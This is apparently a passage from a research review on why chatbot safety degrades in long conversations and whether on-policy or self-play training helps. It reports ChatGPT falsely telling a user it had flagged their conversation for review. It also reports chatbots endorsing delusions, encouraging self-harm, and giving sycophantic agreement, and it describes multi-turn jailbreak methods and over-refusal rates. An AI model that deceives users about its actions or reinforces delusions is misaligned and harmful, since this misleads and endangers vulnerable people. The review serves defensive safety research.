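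Nobody appears to have published this ratio for refusals. The closest large-scale work is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations between users and an older model. After release, OpenAI compares the predicted rate of misbehaviour with the rate in actual use, where the earlier replies are the new model's own. The tests covered four models and about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

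Dividing the rate in actual use by the predicted rate would give something like *R*, but the two settings differ in much more than authorship. Users raise new subjects, and the simulation does not reproduce every feature of the product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes a large part of the prediction error for GPT-5.4 Thinking to this mismatch between the simulated environment and the real one. The conversations also come from ordinary traffic, where gradual jailbreaks are presumably rare.

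A cleaner experiment would start with attacks on the model being tested, chosen before anyone knows whether they succeed. A second model would rewrite each earlier assistant reply, keeping the information, the length and any concessions. The tested model would then write a new final reply to both the original and the rewritten conversation. As a control, it should also answer a version in which it has reworded its own replies, because rewriting might change the result whichever model does it. The rewritten turns should sound natural, or the model may resist the attack because they look inserted.

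A further version would also remove the concessions from the rewritten history. Suppose the model fails 60% of the time after its own history, 57% after the rewritten history, and 20% after the rewritten history without concessions. Then *R* is about 1.05, while the concessions nearly triple the failure rate. That would be strong evidence that the failures depend on the content of the earlier turns and hardly at all on who wrote them.

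If rewriting proves too difficult, researchers could exchange histories between two models, A and B. Let $f_{AB}$ be A's failure rate after a history written by B. The authorship effect is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{f_{AA}\,f_{BB}}{f_{AB}\,f_{BA}}}$$

If A's histories are more dangerous for both models, A can fail more often after its own histories than after B's even when authorship has no effect. Suppose A fails 60% of the time after its own histories and 50% after B's, a ratio of 1.2. If B fails 30% of the time after A's histories and 25% after its own, that ratio is also 1.2, so the formula gives exactly 1, meaning no authorship effect.

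There is no agreed threshold for *R*, but a 95% confidence interval entirely between 0.9 and 1.1 would indicate that authorship is a minor factor. An interval entirely above 1.5 would indicate that it is a major one, especially if *R* grew with the number of self-written turns. An estimate of 1.2 would be consistent with both authorship and content contributing. To estimate a true ratio of 1 to within about 10%, researchers would need roughly 850 independent conversations of each kind if half fail, and about 16,000 if only 5% do. They would also need to test large models, since a value of 1 in an 8-billion-parameter model could mean that the model barely recognises its own text.

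## Does safe behaviour fade in long conversations with no attacker?

An attacker chooses each message to get past a model's refusals, so when a jailbreak succeeds late in a conversation, the cause may be the attacker's skill more than the conversation history. Most people who talk to a chatbot for hours aren't trying to get past its refusals. If models become less safe with them too, attacks can't fully explain why safety fades in long conversations.

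OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on 26 August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. The company wrote that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges, and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

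A conversation doesn't alter the network, so the training itself does not wear away. The same model gives worse answers to a longer history. OpenAI published no failure rates, did not say how long a conversation has to be before the problem appears, and did not explain the cause. At least four causes are possible, and each suggests a different test:

| Possible cause | What should reduce the failures |
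|---|---|
| Length of the history | Shortening it without changing what it conveys |
| The user's influence | Changing the user's messages |
| Training that rewards agreement | Training the same base model without that reward |
| The model's own earlier statements | Replacing them with safer ones |

Only the last of these is close to exposure bias.

### A million words with ChatGPT

For nearly a month around May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks in a series of delusions. It told him that the fate of the world was in his hands, that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). According to Adler, OpenAI's safety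 tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had marked the conversation for human review, and repeated this hours later. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT has no such function. Brooks had stopped believing the story by then, so agreement with his delusions can't explain these replies. But he wanted the conversation reported, and a model that tends to please users may claim to have done so. Models also invent abilities in short conversations.

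The case can't establish a cause. Adler studied these transcripts because the conversation had gone badly wrong, and nobody knows how it would have gone with a different user or what would have happened if ChatGPT had rejected the first false claim.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

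After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on about twice as long as it did after other messages. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them. The participants came forward because of the harm, so these rates don't apply to ordinary users.

### Drift in simulated conversations

Researchers can control more when a language model plays the user. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several authors from Anthropic, examined persona drift, in which a model moves away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions normally and in 275 roles, such as a ghost or a jester. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average internal activity in the two conditions:

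$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\bar h_{\text{roles}}$$

The further a reply's internal activity lies along *v*, the more it resembles the model's normal assistant behaviour.

Three other models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations per subject for each pairing. The tested models wrote all their own replies. They stayed close to normal in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models did this with all three simulated users. Length alone can't explain the drift, because the coding conversations could be just as long.

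The latest user message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis (*R²* of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect) but little of the change since the model's previous reply (0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and less on where the model was before, which would count against a slow build-up. But the high *R²* values may partly reflect the subject of the whole conversation, because a message about grief or debugging also indicates what kind of conversation it belongs to, and those conversations differ in their average position.

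Lu and colleagues tested whether drift, which is not harmful in itself, makes harm more likely. They asked a model to play a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

They then stopped the models from drifting with a method called activation capping:

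$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Here *h* is the activity at one layer, $\langle h,v\rangle$ is its position along the axis, and τ is a floor. When the position falls below the floor, the method raises it to the floor. Otherwise, it leaves the activity unchanged. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

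Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, this time with capping but with the same user messages. In one of the original conversations, Llama 3.3 70B came to claim a special relationship with a distressed simulated user and eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it treated the user's messages as signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. So the user's messages did not make the bad outcome inevitable. But capping changed every reply, so later replies also followed healthier earlier ones, and we can't tell from the replay how much that helped. The replays also cover only a few hand-picked conversations.

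*Lost in Delusion* (2026) separates the effect of a user's delusional beliefs from the effect of their distress. A Qwen model plays users whose distress emerges in one of three patterns, and the paper compares conversations that follow the same pattern with and without delusional beliefs. Each conversation has 16 turns, and the tested chatbot writes its own replies.

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) instead gives fifteen models the same 30-message user script, in which the user slides from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. The paper describes four trajectories of model behaviour, so models respond differently to the same escalation.

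### Adding hundreds of earlier messages

These simulations are all much shorter than Brooks's conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested longer histories using real chats from 18 people who reported harm. Its main test replays stretches of up to 20 messages. The tested model answers each user message, but the history for the next message contains the original chatbot's reply instead of the tested model's. About 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o and 8% from GPT-5 models, and the source of most of the rest is unknown.

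In a further experiment, the researchers put 350 more messages from the original conversation before each stretch, and the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Failing to discourage self-harm is much less serious than helping with it, which GPT-5.4 never did in the main test. The test also scores every reply in a stretch, so some of these replies may not have needed a warning.

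The extra messages might do harm through their number or through the bad replies they contain. To separate the two, Moore and colleagues fitted

$$y=\alpha+\beta_d\,\frac{N}{100}+\beta_p\,\frac{p}{0.1}+\varepsilon$$

where *y* is 1 if a reply shows the behaviour in question, *N* is the number of added messages, and *p* is the share of earlier assistant replies that showed the same behaviour. With *p* held fixed, 100 more messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and romantic or friendly attachment by about 6. They lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. Flattery and help with harm did not clearly change.

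This is the best evidence here that a longer history matters even when the share of bad replies stays the same. But the regression does not control for the hundreds of user statements in the extra messages. Adding the same amount of neutral text, as in Serval's bookkeeping experiment, would be a cleaner test of length. The self-harm results also rest on 40 stretches of conversation from six people, and the results for longer histories include only conversations with enough earlier messages.

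Other models wrote the earlier replies, so the experiment doesn't measure how GPT-5.4 responds to its own. If GPT-5.4 had written them, it might have steered the conversation somewhere safer, or it might have been more lenient towards its own statements, as GPT-5 was when rating its own code.

When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, it endorsed delusions in 36.7% of replies, compared with 85.4% in the original chats, so a bad conversation history doesn't make another bad reply inevitable. The researchers had selected stretches with bad replies, so some improvement was likely on a second try. The original product may also have supplied instructions or memories that the replay lacked.

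### How long does a delusional statement matter?

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's influence on itself. They used the logs of 19 people, in which an automated classifier had marked every message that endorsed a delusion. In their statistical model, each such message makes later ones more likely, and its influence then decays. After *k* more chatbot replies, one message still adds

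$$\beta e^{-\lambda k}$$

to the log-odds that the chatbot endorses a delusion. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

For a user's message, β is 5.68 and λ is 1.51. For the chatbot's own message, they are 1.25 and 0.27. The formula then gives:

| Chatbot replies later | Effect of a user's delusional message | Effect of the chatbot's own |
|---|---|---|
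| 1 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

The user has more influence on the chatbot's next reply, but the chatbot's own statements influence its replies for longer. Averaged over all the chatbot's messages, its influence on itself was 1.09, while the user's influence on it was 0.24. The gap is partly because chatbots endorsed delusions more often, in 28.6% of their messages compared with 15.3% of users' messages.

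If the chatbots' own statements cause this persistence, the main danger in a long conversation is close to the self-conditioning seen in running totals. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after writing a harmful message, as well as whether it avoids writing one. But they caution that their evidence consists only of patterns over time, and they did not replace a chatbot's earlier statements to see whether the later ones improved. A shared subject could also produce the persistence, because a chatbot helping to develop a false theory of physics will keep endorsing it for as long as the theory is the topic.

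### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo, physicists at George Washington University, claim in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) that they can predict when a model will switch from good output to bad. Their earlier version, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), was based on a single attention head, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier words. The newer version represents the conversation so far as a list of numbers, **C**, taken from inside the model. It uses similar lists, **B** for good answers and **D** for bad ones, each averaged over six example phrases.

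Two numbers decide the forecast. The first, $x=\mathbf C\cdot\mathbf D-\mathbf C\cdot\mathbf B$, is positive if the conversation is already closer to the bad answers than to the good ones, and the formula then predicts bad output at once. The second, $s=\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf D-\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B$, is positive if good output itself leads towards bad output. If *x* is negative and *s* is positive, good output comes first, and the switch comes after about

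$$\frac{|x|}{s}\;e^{\,\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf C-\mathbf B\cdot\mathbf B}$$

sentences or phrases. If *x* is −2, *s* is 0.5 and the exponential is 1, the model produces four good sentences before the first bad one.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. It correctly predicted whether bad output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. But the 21 cases are the same three questions put to related models, and none of those models had safety training, so they had no learned refusals that could fade.

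The evidence on long conversations comes from a regression on 207,443 chatbot messages in logs that Moore and colleagues collected. The odds of a bad message did not clearly change with conversation length (odds ratio 1.04, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.17). They were 4.7 times as high with more bad content earlier in the conversation, and 2.7 times as high when the user's last message was bad.

Ordinary self-conditioning also predicts that bad content leads to more of it, so Johnson and Huo go too far when they argue that only their theory predicts this pattern. The regression used labels on messages and never calculated **C**, **B** or **D**, so it did not test the formula. The two larger odds ratios are also hard to compare, since one is for a share of the history and the other is for a single message. Their later paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), extends the theory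 to competition among several kinds of output and reports good agreement across model families.

The regression found no length effect, but this does not necessarily contradict *DelusionEval*, which adds history in front of the same user messages. The regression compares messages across conversations that differ in many ways besides length. *DelusionEval* is stronger evidence about GPT-5.4, and the regression mostly describes GPT-4o.

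### Does training for agreement explain it?

Public discussion mostly blames sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Moore and colleagues found signs of it in more than 70% of the chatbot messages in their logs. RLHF can encourage sycophancy if the people comparing replies prefer those that agree with them.

Sycophancy probably leads to worse replies over time because the user's claims become more extreme while the model's readiness to agree stays the same. Sycophancy alone wouldn't explain a decline, since a model that agrees too readily should do so from the first message.

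*DelusionEval* offers indirect evidence about training. All the models answered the same histories of user messages and earlier replies, so the differences in their behaviour must come from the models. The rate of delusional behaviour was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. But these models differ in much more than how their training rewarded agreement. None of these studies trained one base model with and without that reward and put both versions through the same long conversations, which would be needed to isolate its effect.

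### Longer tests and newer models

In July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that an evaluation should reflect the "distribution and horizon length" of real use. It was discussing agents that work alone for hours or days, one of which had behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests missed. OpenAI's models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and training on that skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. This suggests that some of the fading is a memory problem that training can reduce, though OpenAI gave no figures, and emotional conversations may be different.

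The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's finding that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced that safe responses in long conversations had improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, leaving a 10% failure rate.

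*DelusionEval* allows a comparison across companies. These are the shares of replies that showed each behaviour in its main test:

| Model | Endorses a delusion | Discourages self-harm | Facilitates self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0.0% |
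| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o, but Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions more often than GPT-4o, so newer models are not reliably safer. OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, and its automated judge was an OpenAI model. In earlier checks, the judge agreed with human labels about 80% of the time.

These scores come from stretches of at most 20 messages, and the researchers published the effect of much longer histories only for GPT-5.4. They also tested the models through programming interfaces, whereas most people use an app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares programming interfaces with apps in 56 conversations of 20 turns.

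## Does training on the model's own output work better?

Transcripts can't cover every conversation history a model will produce, so several groups have had the model write its own training text and corrected the model's behavior on that text. Their models usually became safer. But most of these experiments also changed other things, such as the amount of multi-turn data or how replies were scored in training, so the self-written text may not be the cause. Single replies are the simplest place to start because they have no earlier turns.

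### A teacher that scores the student's words

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a reply, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a safer teacher model at every token. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the reply and the student learns to predict it. The on-policy version resembles the imitation learning algorithm DAgger, with the teacher as the expert.

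Suppose that after a dangerous request the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. KL(teacher ‖ student) is then 0.70 nats, and training reduces it. Where the two models already agree, the divergence is zero and there is nothing to correct. If the student samples "Sure", the teacher also scores what comes after it, a position that never occurs in a transcript of plain refusals.

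Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, apply this in a method called OPSA. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the student with an extra instruction *c* that the student never sees. It encourages refusal when the request is harmful and helpfulness when it is harmless. For a request *q* and a student reply *y*, the loss is

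$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid q)}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,q,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

The choice of instruction matters a lot. The researchers tried 30 instructions and measured how often each turned an unsafe answer from the original model into a safe one. Among three instructions with rates between 9% and 78%, those with higher rates before training led to fewer harmful answers after training on all three models they checked.

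OPSA did better than an earlier method, ThinkSafe, on all five models, as measured by a combined safety score out of 100. In ThinkSafe, the model also writes its own training text, but it does so in advance with a refusal instruction in the prompt, and then learns to imitate the answers that a classifier judged safe. OPSA scored 8.85 points higher than ThinkSafe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 5.49 higher on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, but only 0.30 higher on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3.

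The score combines three rates of harmful answers with two rates of needless refusal, so a higher score doesn't always mean much less harm. On the smallest Qwen3, harmful answers fell from 19.0% to 15.4% and needless refusals fell from 14.8% to 6.4%. The drop in refusals accounts for about 60% of the gain in score. On the 1.7-billion-parameter version, harmful answers fell much further, from 13.8% to 3.9%, but needless refusals rose from 4.6% to 11.9%.

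Both methods used the same prompts and made the same number of passes through them. But OPSA's loss uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while ThinkSafe's uses only the token that appears in the text. OPSA also has to generate new replies throughout training. Measuring how much the fresh text contributed would require training on ThinkSafe's fixed answers with OPSA's loss.

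The jailbreak results are consistent with the idea that practice on flawed openings helps. When an attacker prefilled the start of a reply, the average success rate on the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 14.3% with ThinkSafe and 3.6% with OPSA, and OPSA brought the rate to zero on two of the Qwen3 models. But PAIR, an automated attacker that keeps revising its request in response to the model's replies, is more like a gradual jailbreak than prefilling is. Against PAIR, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

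### Correcting only a few words

*SafeSteer* (Li, An et al., 2026) built a teacher by changing the model's internal activity instead of its instructions. It added a fixed "refusal direction" to one layer, which makes the model refuse everything, including harmless requests. A student that copied this teacher completely would do the same, so *SafeSteer* corrected the student's probabilities only for the 50 tokens that the refusal direction promoted most consistently.

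With 100 harmful requests as training data, SafeSteer reduced the average rate of harmful answers on Qwen2.5-7B from 4.6% to 1.5%. The best competing method reached 3.8%. Scores on general ability hardly changed. On Llama-3-8B, SafeSteer reduced the rate only from 3.8% to 3.5%, while one of the older methods reached 2.5%.

SafeSteer took its 100 requests from a dataset that most of the competing methods trained on in full, so more data can't explain its good results on Qwen. But the unusual teacher, the restriction to 50 tokens and the student writing its own replies could all explain them. The seven safety tests contain only harmful requests and the other five tests measure general ability, so none was designed to detect needless refusals, an obvious risk with a teacher that refuses everything.

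### When the teacher writes instead

*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of distillation more directly. The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining, for example by rewriting unsafe web pages as refusals or educational articles. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a similar model with ordinary pretraining. After each version had finished safety training, the researchers trained it on school mathematics problems, because even harmless further training often weakens refusals. The table shows average attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests.

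| Safety training of SmolLM2-1.7B | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| SafeLM writes, student predicts | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Student writes, SafeLM scores | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Student writes, an ordinary safety-trained model scores | 1.8% | 15.8% |

Before the mathematics training, the two students of SafeLM looked equally safe. Afterwards, the off-policy student was slightly less robust on average than the model with ordinary safety training, doing better on two of the four tests and worse on the other two. The on-policy student's advantage is much clearer.

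In the last row, where the teacher had ordinary safety training, the on-policy student was no more robust than the others. The benefit therefore depended on combining self-written text with an unusual teacher.

The two students of SafeLM learned from the same safety prompts, but both their training text and their losses differed. The on-policy loss used the direction of KL divergence that mainly penalises the student for giving high probability to words the teacher gives low probability, while the off-policy loss used the opposite direction, which mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to words the teacher gives high probability. The on-policy loss may be better at suppressing harmful words regardless of where the training text came from.

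The advantage disappeared when Shang and colleagues replaced 20% or more of the mathematics data with harmful examples. At 10%, the on-policy student gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training. These experiments tested whether safety training survives further training, but not whether it holds up in a long conversation.

### Live conversations on ordinary tasks

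Wang and colleagues tested whether live practice helps across turns by training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to tutor a student in mathematics and to help a user edit a document. In live training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user. For each task, the two models held 32 separate conversations of up to seven rounds, and training favoured the conversations that ended with a better answer. The static version of the method took its histories from recorded conversations instead.

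Each figure below is the average of three runs on 200 test tasks, with the standard deviation between runs. The editing score measures how closely the final document matches a reference text.

| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Static histories | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Live, simulator following a prompt | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
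| Live, calibrated simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

Live training raised mathematics accuracy with both the calibrated and the prompted simulator. The result with the calibrated simulator is more convincing, because the three runs with the prompted one varied a lot. In editing, live training with the prompted simulator left the model worse than no training, and live training with the calibrated simulator had no clear advantage over training on static histories.

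Wang and colleagues report that the prompted simulator tended to accept wrong answers or reveal part of the correct one. Revealing part of the answer seems the more likely cause here, because the reward depended on the final document and not on whether the user was satisfied. A model trained with such hints will do badly with users who give none.

Calibrating the simulator meant training it to imitate the user's side of recorded conversations. A much larger Qwen model had played the user in those conversations, although the paper describes them as human interaction patterns. The same model also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The calibrated simulator therefore matched the test user more closely, but the experiment can't show that it was closer to a person.

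The static version is a fairer comparison than this suggests, because its logs also came from conversations with that large model. The assistant turns in those logs apparently came from the starting Gemma model. If so, both versions trained on Gemma's own histories, and live training differed in using more recent histories and in training the model at every turn towards a good final outcome. Live training also generated more text for each task.

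### How far can a bad simulator mislead training?

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the difference between a model's average total reward with real users, $J_{\text{real}}$, and with a simulator, $J_{\text{sim}}$:

$$|J_{\text{real}}-J_{\text{sim}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\delta_i$$

*H* is the number of turns and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one turn. The simulator's error $\delta_i$ is the absolute difference between the real user's and the simulator's probabilities for each possible next message, summed over those messages and averaged over the histories that arise with real users. As in the argument about the model's own errors, the factor $H-i$ gives early errors more weight, so the limit grows with the square of *H*.

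For a seven-turn conversation with an error of 0.05 in each turn, the limit is 28 × 0.05, or 1.4 times the largest reward. That limit is useless in these experiments, where the only reward comes at the end and lies between 0 and 1. Because a single reward can be wrong only once, the same proof gives a lower limit of 7 × 0.05, or 0.35, which grows in proportion to the conversation's length. The quadratic growth that the paper emphasises therefore overstates the danger for its own tasks.

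For safety training, the formula is more useful as a warning than as a guarantee. Harmless differences in wording make $\delta_i$ large even for a good simulator. The formula also averages over a fixed population of users, but an attacker can search for the messages that the simulator never sent.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

One response is to let the simulated attacker improve along with the model. In strict self-play, one model plays both sides. A looser version uses two models that are updated in turn. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier method, GPO, which treats attack and defence as a two-player game and looks for an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. GPO covers only single exchanges, and their own method, MTSA, extends this kind of training to conversations.

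MTSA scores a reply by how the conversation ends. If two replies, *r* and *r′*, to the same history *s* lead to final scores *R* and *R′*, the target model minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2$$

This makes the model favour one reply over the other in proportion to how much better the conversation ended, with η controlling the size of the change. A reply that seems harmless but leads to trouble two turns later therefore becomes less likely. The attacker learns from pairs of its own messages and is rewarded for drawing unsafe replies and for variety. Its success rate against the original Zephyr-7B model rose from 67.0% to 74.5% over the three rounds.

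The next table shows attack success rates on Zephyr-7B after three rounds. MART is an older method that also updates the attacker and the target in turn, but it uses single exchanges.

| Test | Original | MART | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTSA's own final attacker | 74.5% | 48.5% | 23.5% |
| CoSafe (multi-turn scripts) | 41.2% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| BeaverTails (single requests) | 24.5% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
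| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 43.5% | – | 12.5% |
| RedQueen (multi-turn) | 57.5% | – | 19.5% |

Since both methods keep updating the attacks, MTSA's lead over MART suggests a benefit from multi-turn practice or from scoring how conversations end. It doesn't show that the target model had to write the conversation histories itself, because Guo and colleagues never trained a model on the same conversations with the assistant turns rewritten by another model. They estimate that MTSA uses 2,158 tokens, about 20% more than the 1,792 used when training on only the last turn, but they consider the extra compute small because most of the additional tokens come from generation rather than training.

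The paper's evidence on false refusals is contradictory. Zephyr-7B's false refusal rate on XSTest fell from 28.3% to 23.1%, but elsewhere the paper says the model's false refusal rate rose by 5.62%.

### How much comes from multi-turn data alone?

Hu and colleagues provide the best breakdown so far, for models that handle images as well as text. Their SaFeR-Steer method starts with imitation of safe multi-turn dialogues. In the live stage against a tutor model, the model holds five conversations from each starting point, and training makes the replies in the better ones more probable. The reward for a conversation is

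$$R=\lambda\min_t r_t+(1-\lambda)\,\bar r$$

where $r_t$ is the score of one reply and $\bar r$ is the average. Suppose four replies score 0.9 and one scores 0.1. The average is 0.74, but with λ at 0.5 the reward drops to 0.42.

The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with parts of the method left out. The table gives the share of test dialogues that met their safety threshold.

| Training | Dialogues that passed |
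|---|---|
| None | 12.6% |
| Imitation of single-turn answers | 21.8% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 17.1% |
| Imitation of multi-turn dialogues | 41.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning without adaptive attacks | 51.1% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with adaptive attacks | 55.5% |

Imitating multi-turn dialogues accounted for 29 of the 43 percentage points gained. Another model wrote the answers in those dialogues, so those 29 points did not come from self-written histories. The live stage added the other 14 points, about 4.5 of them from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

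Even those 14 points may not be due to the model having written the histories itself. The live stage also added 2,000 dialogues, a new reward and more computing time, and Hu and colleagues did not give the imitation-only model an equal amount of extra training. The live stage also depended on the earlier imitation training, without which the model reached only 24.5%.

On-policy training does not always help. In the third row of the table, the model became slightly worse in conversations after training on its own answers to single requests.

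The pass rates set a strict standard for style as well as safety, since a bare refusal scores only 0 on a scale from −3 to 3. A simpler measure, the share of dialogues with at least one unsafe reply, fell from 82.1% to 32.2% in the finished model. The helpfulness score doesn't penalise correct refusals, but it doesn't separately measure how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Reinforcement learning can also improve safety with static histories. In *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three cooperating models write 11,270 dialogues with images. They used about 7,000 of these for static-history training and gave more weight to turns where the model was sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe. They report that attack success fell by more than 10% on two 7-billion-parameter models. The SaFeR-Steer study also included one of these models, but the training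 data and tests differ too much to say which method is better.

To test this directly, researchers could save every history one model produces while training live against the tutor. They would then train two copies of a different model, one on the saved histories and one live, with the same reward, number of generated tokens and tests. Both copies would face attacks of similar difficulty, but only the live copy would see its own earlier replies. The attacks on the live copy would also respond to those replies, so a third copy, trained with the saved user messages but its own replies, would help separate the effect of seeing its own replies from the effect of attacks that adapt to them.

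### Better training on single exchanges

Li and colleagues' TRACE is the strongest evidence that safety training may not need live conversations. It halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on several models, using only 400 harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, as training data. Across five models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, seven multi-turn attacks succeeded an average of 29.0% of the time after TRACE training, compared with 51.9% for the best competing method on each model, trained on the same 400 examples. Five of the seven attacks adapted to the model's replies.

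The two methods therefore had equal data, but TRACE used more computing time, taking 2.98 hours on Llama-3.1-8B compared with 1.53 for direct preference optimisation. The size of the improvement is also uncertain for Qwen-3.5-27B, because the paper gives the untrained model exactly the same success rates as Llama-3.1-8B on all seven multi-turn attacks, which looks like a copying error.

Li and colleagues explain when safety learned from single requests should carry over. In simplified notation, the expected number of unsafe replies in a conversation is at most

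$$\big[1-\rho\,(1-e^{2\varepsilon-\Delta})\big]B+L$$

*B* is the original model's risk of choosing unsafe words in the situations the trained model encounters. A share ρ of that risk comes from situations with the same harmful purpose as a training example. In those examples, training has reduced the probability of unsafe words by a factor of at least $e^{\Delta}$. ε is how much that probability can differ between a training example and the matching moment in a conversation, and *L* is any risk that training has added elsewhere.

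With ρ at 0.8, Δ at 2, ε at 0.5 and no added risk, the limit is 49% of *B*. If ε rises to 1, the conversation differs so much from the example that the formula no longer guarantees a reduction. Attackers who use gradual jailbreaks try to create this difference. The formula doesn't prove that TRACE makes a model safer, because *B* refers to the situations the new model meets, not those the old one would have met. But it identifies a quantity researchers could measure on real attacks.

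Extra caution accounts for only part of TRACE's success. At the default setting, Llama-3.1-8B refused about three times as many safe XSTest questions as before. A milder setting reduced these refusals to 12.2%, close to W-DOOR's 11.8%, but multi-turn attacks still succeeded only 31.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for W-DOOR. At that milder setting, the model still refused safe questions at roughly twice its original rate.

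The results show that better use of static data can achieve a lot, but they leave open whether live training would add anything, because Li and colleagues did not compare TRACE with any live method or apply live training on top of it. TRACE also left some attacks largely effective. X-Teaming, an adaptive attack, still succeeded 54.0% of the time on average and 76.7% of the time on Qwen-3.5-9B.

### Learning to resist one attacker

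A model that trains against a simulated attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's strategies and remain vulnerable to others. MTSA's results suggest the problem is limited. The target's failure rate fell by 68% against the attacker it had trained with, and by 71% and 66% against ActorAttack and RedQueen. However, the training attacker's strategies were based on categories of existing multi-turn attacks, so these two attacks may not have been very new to the target.

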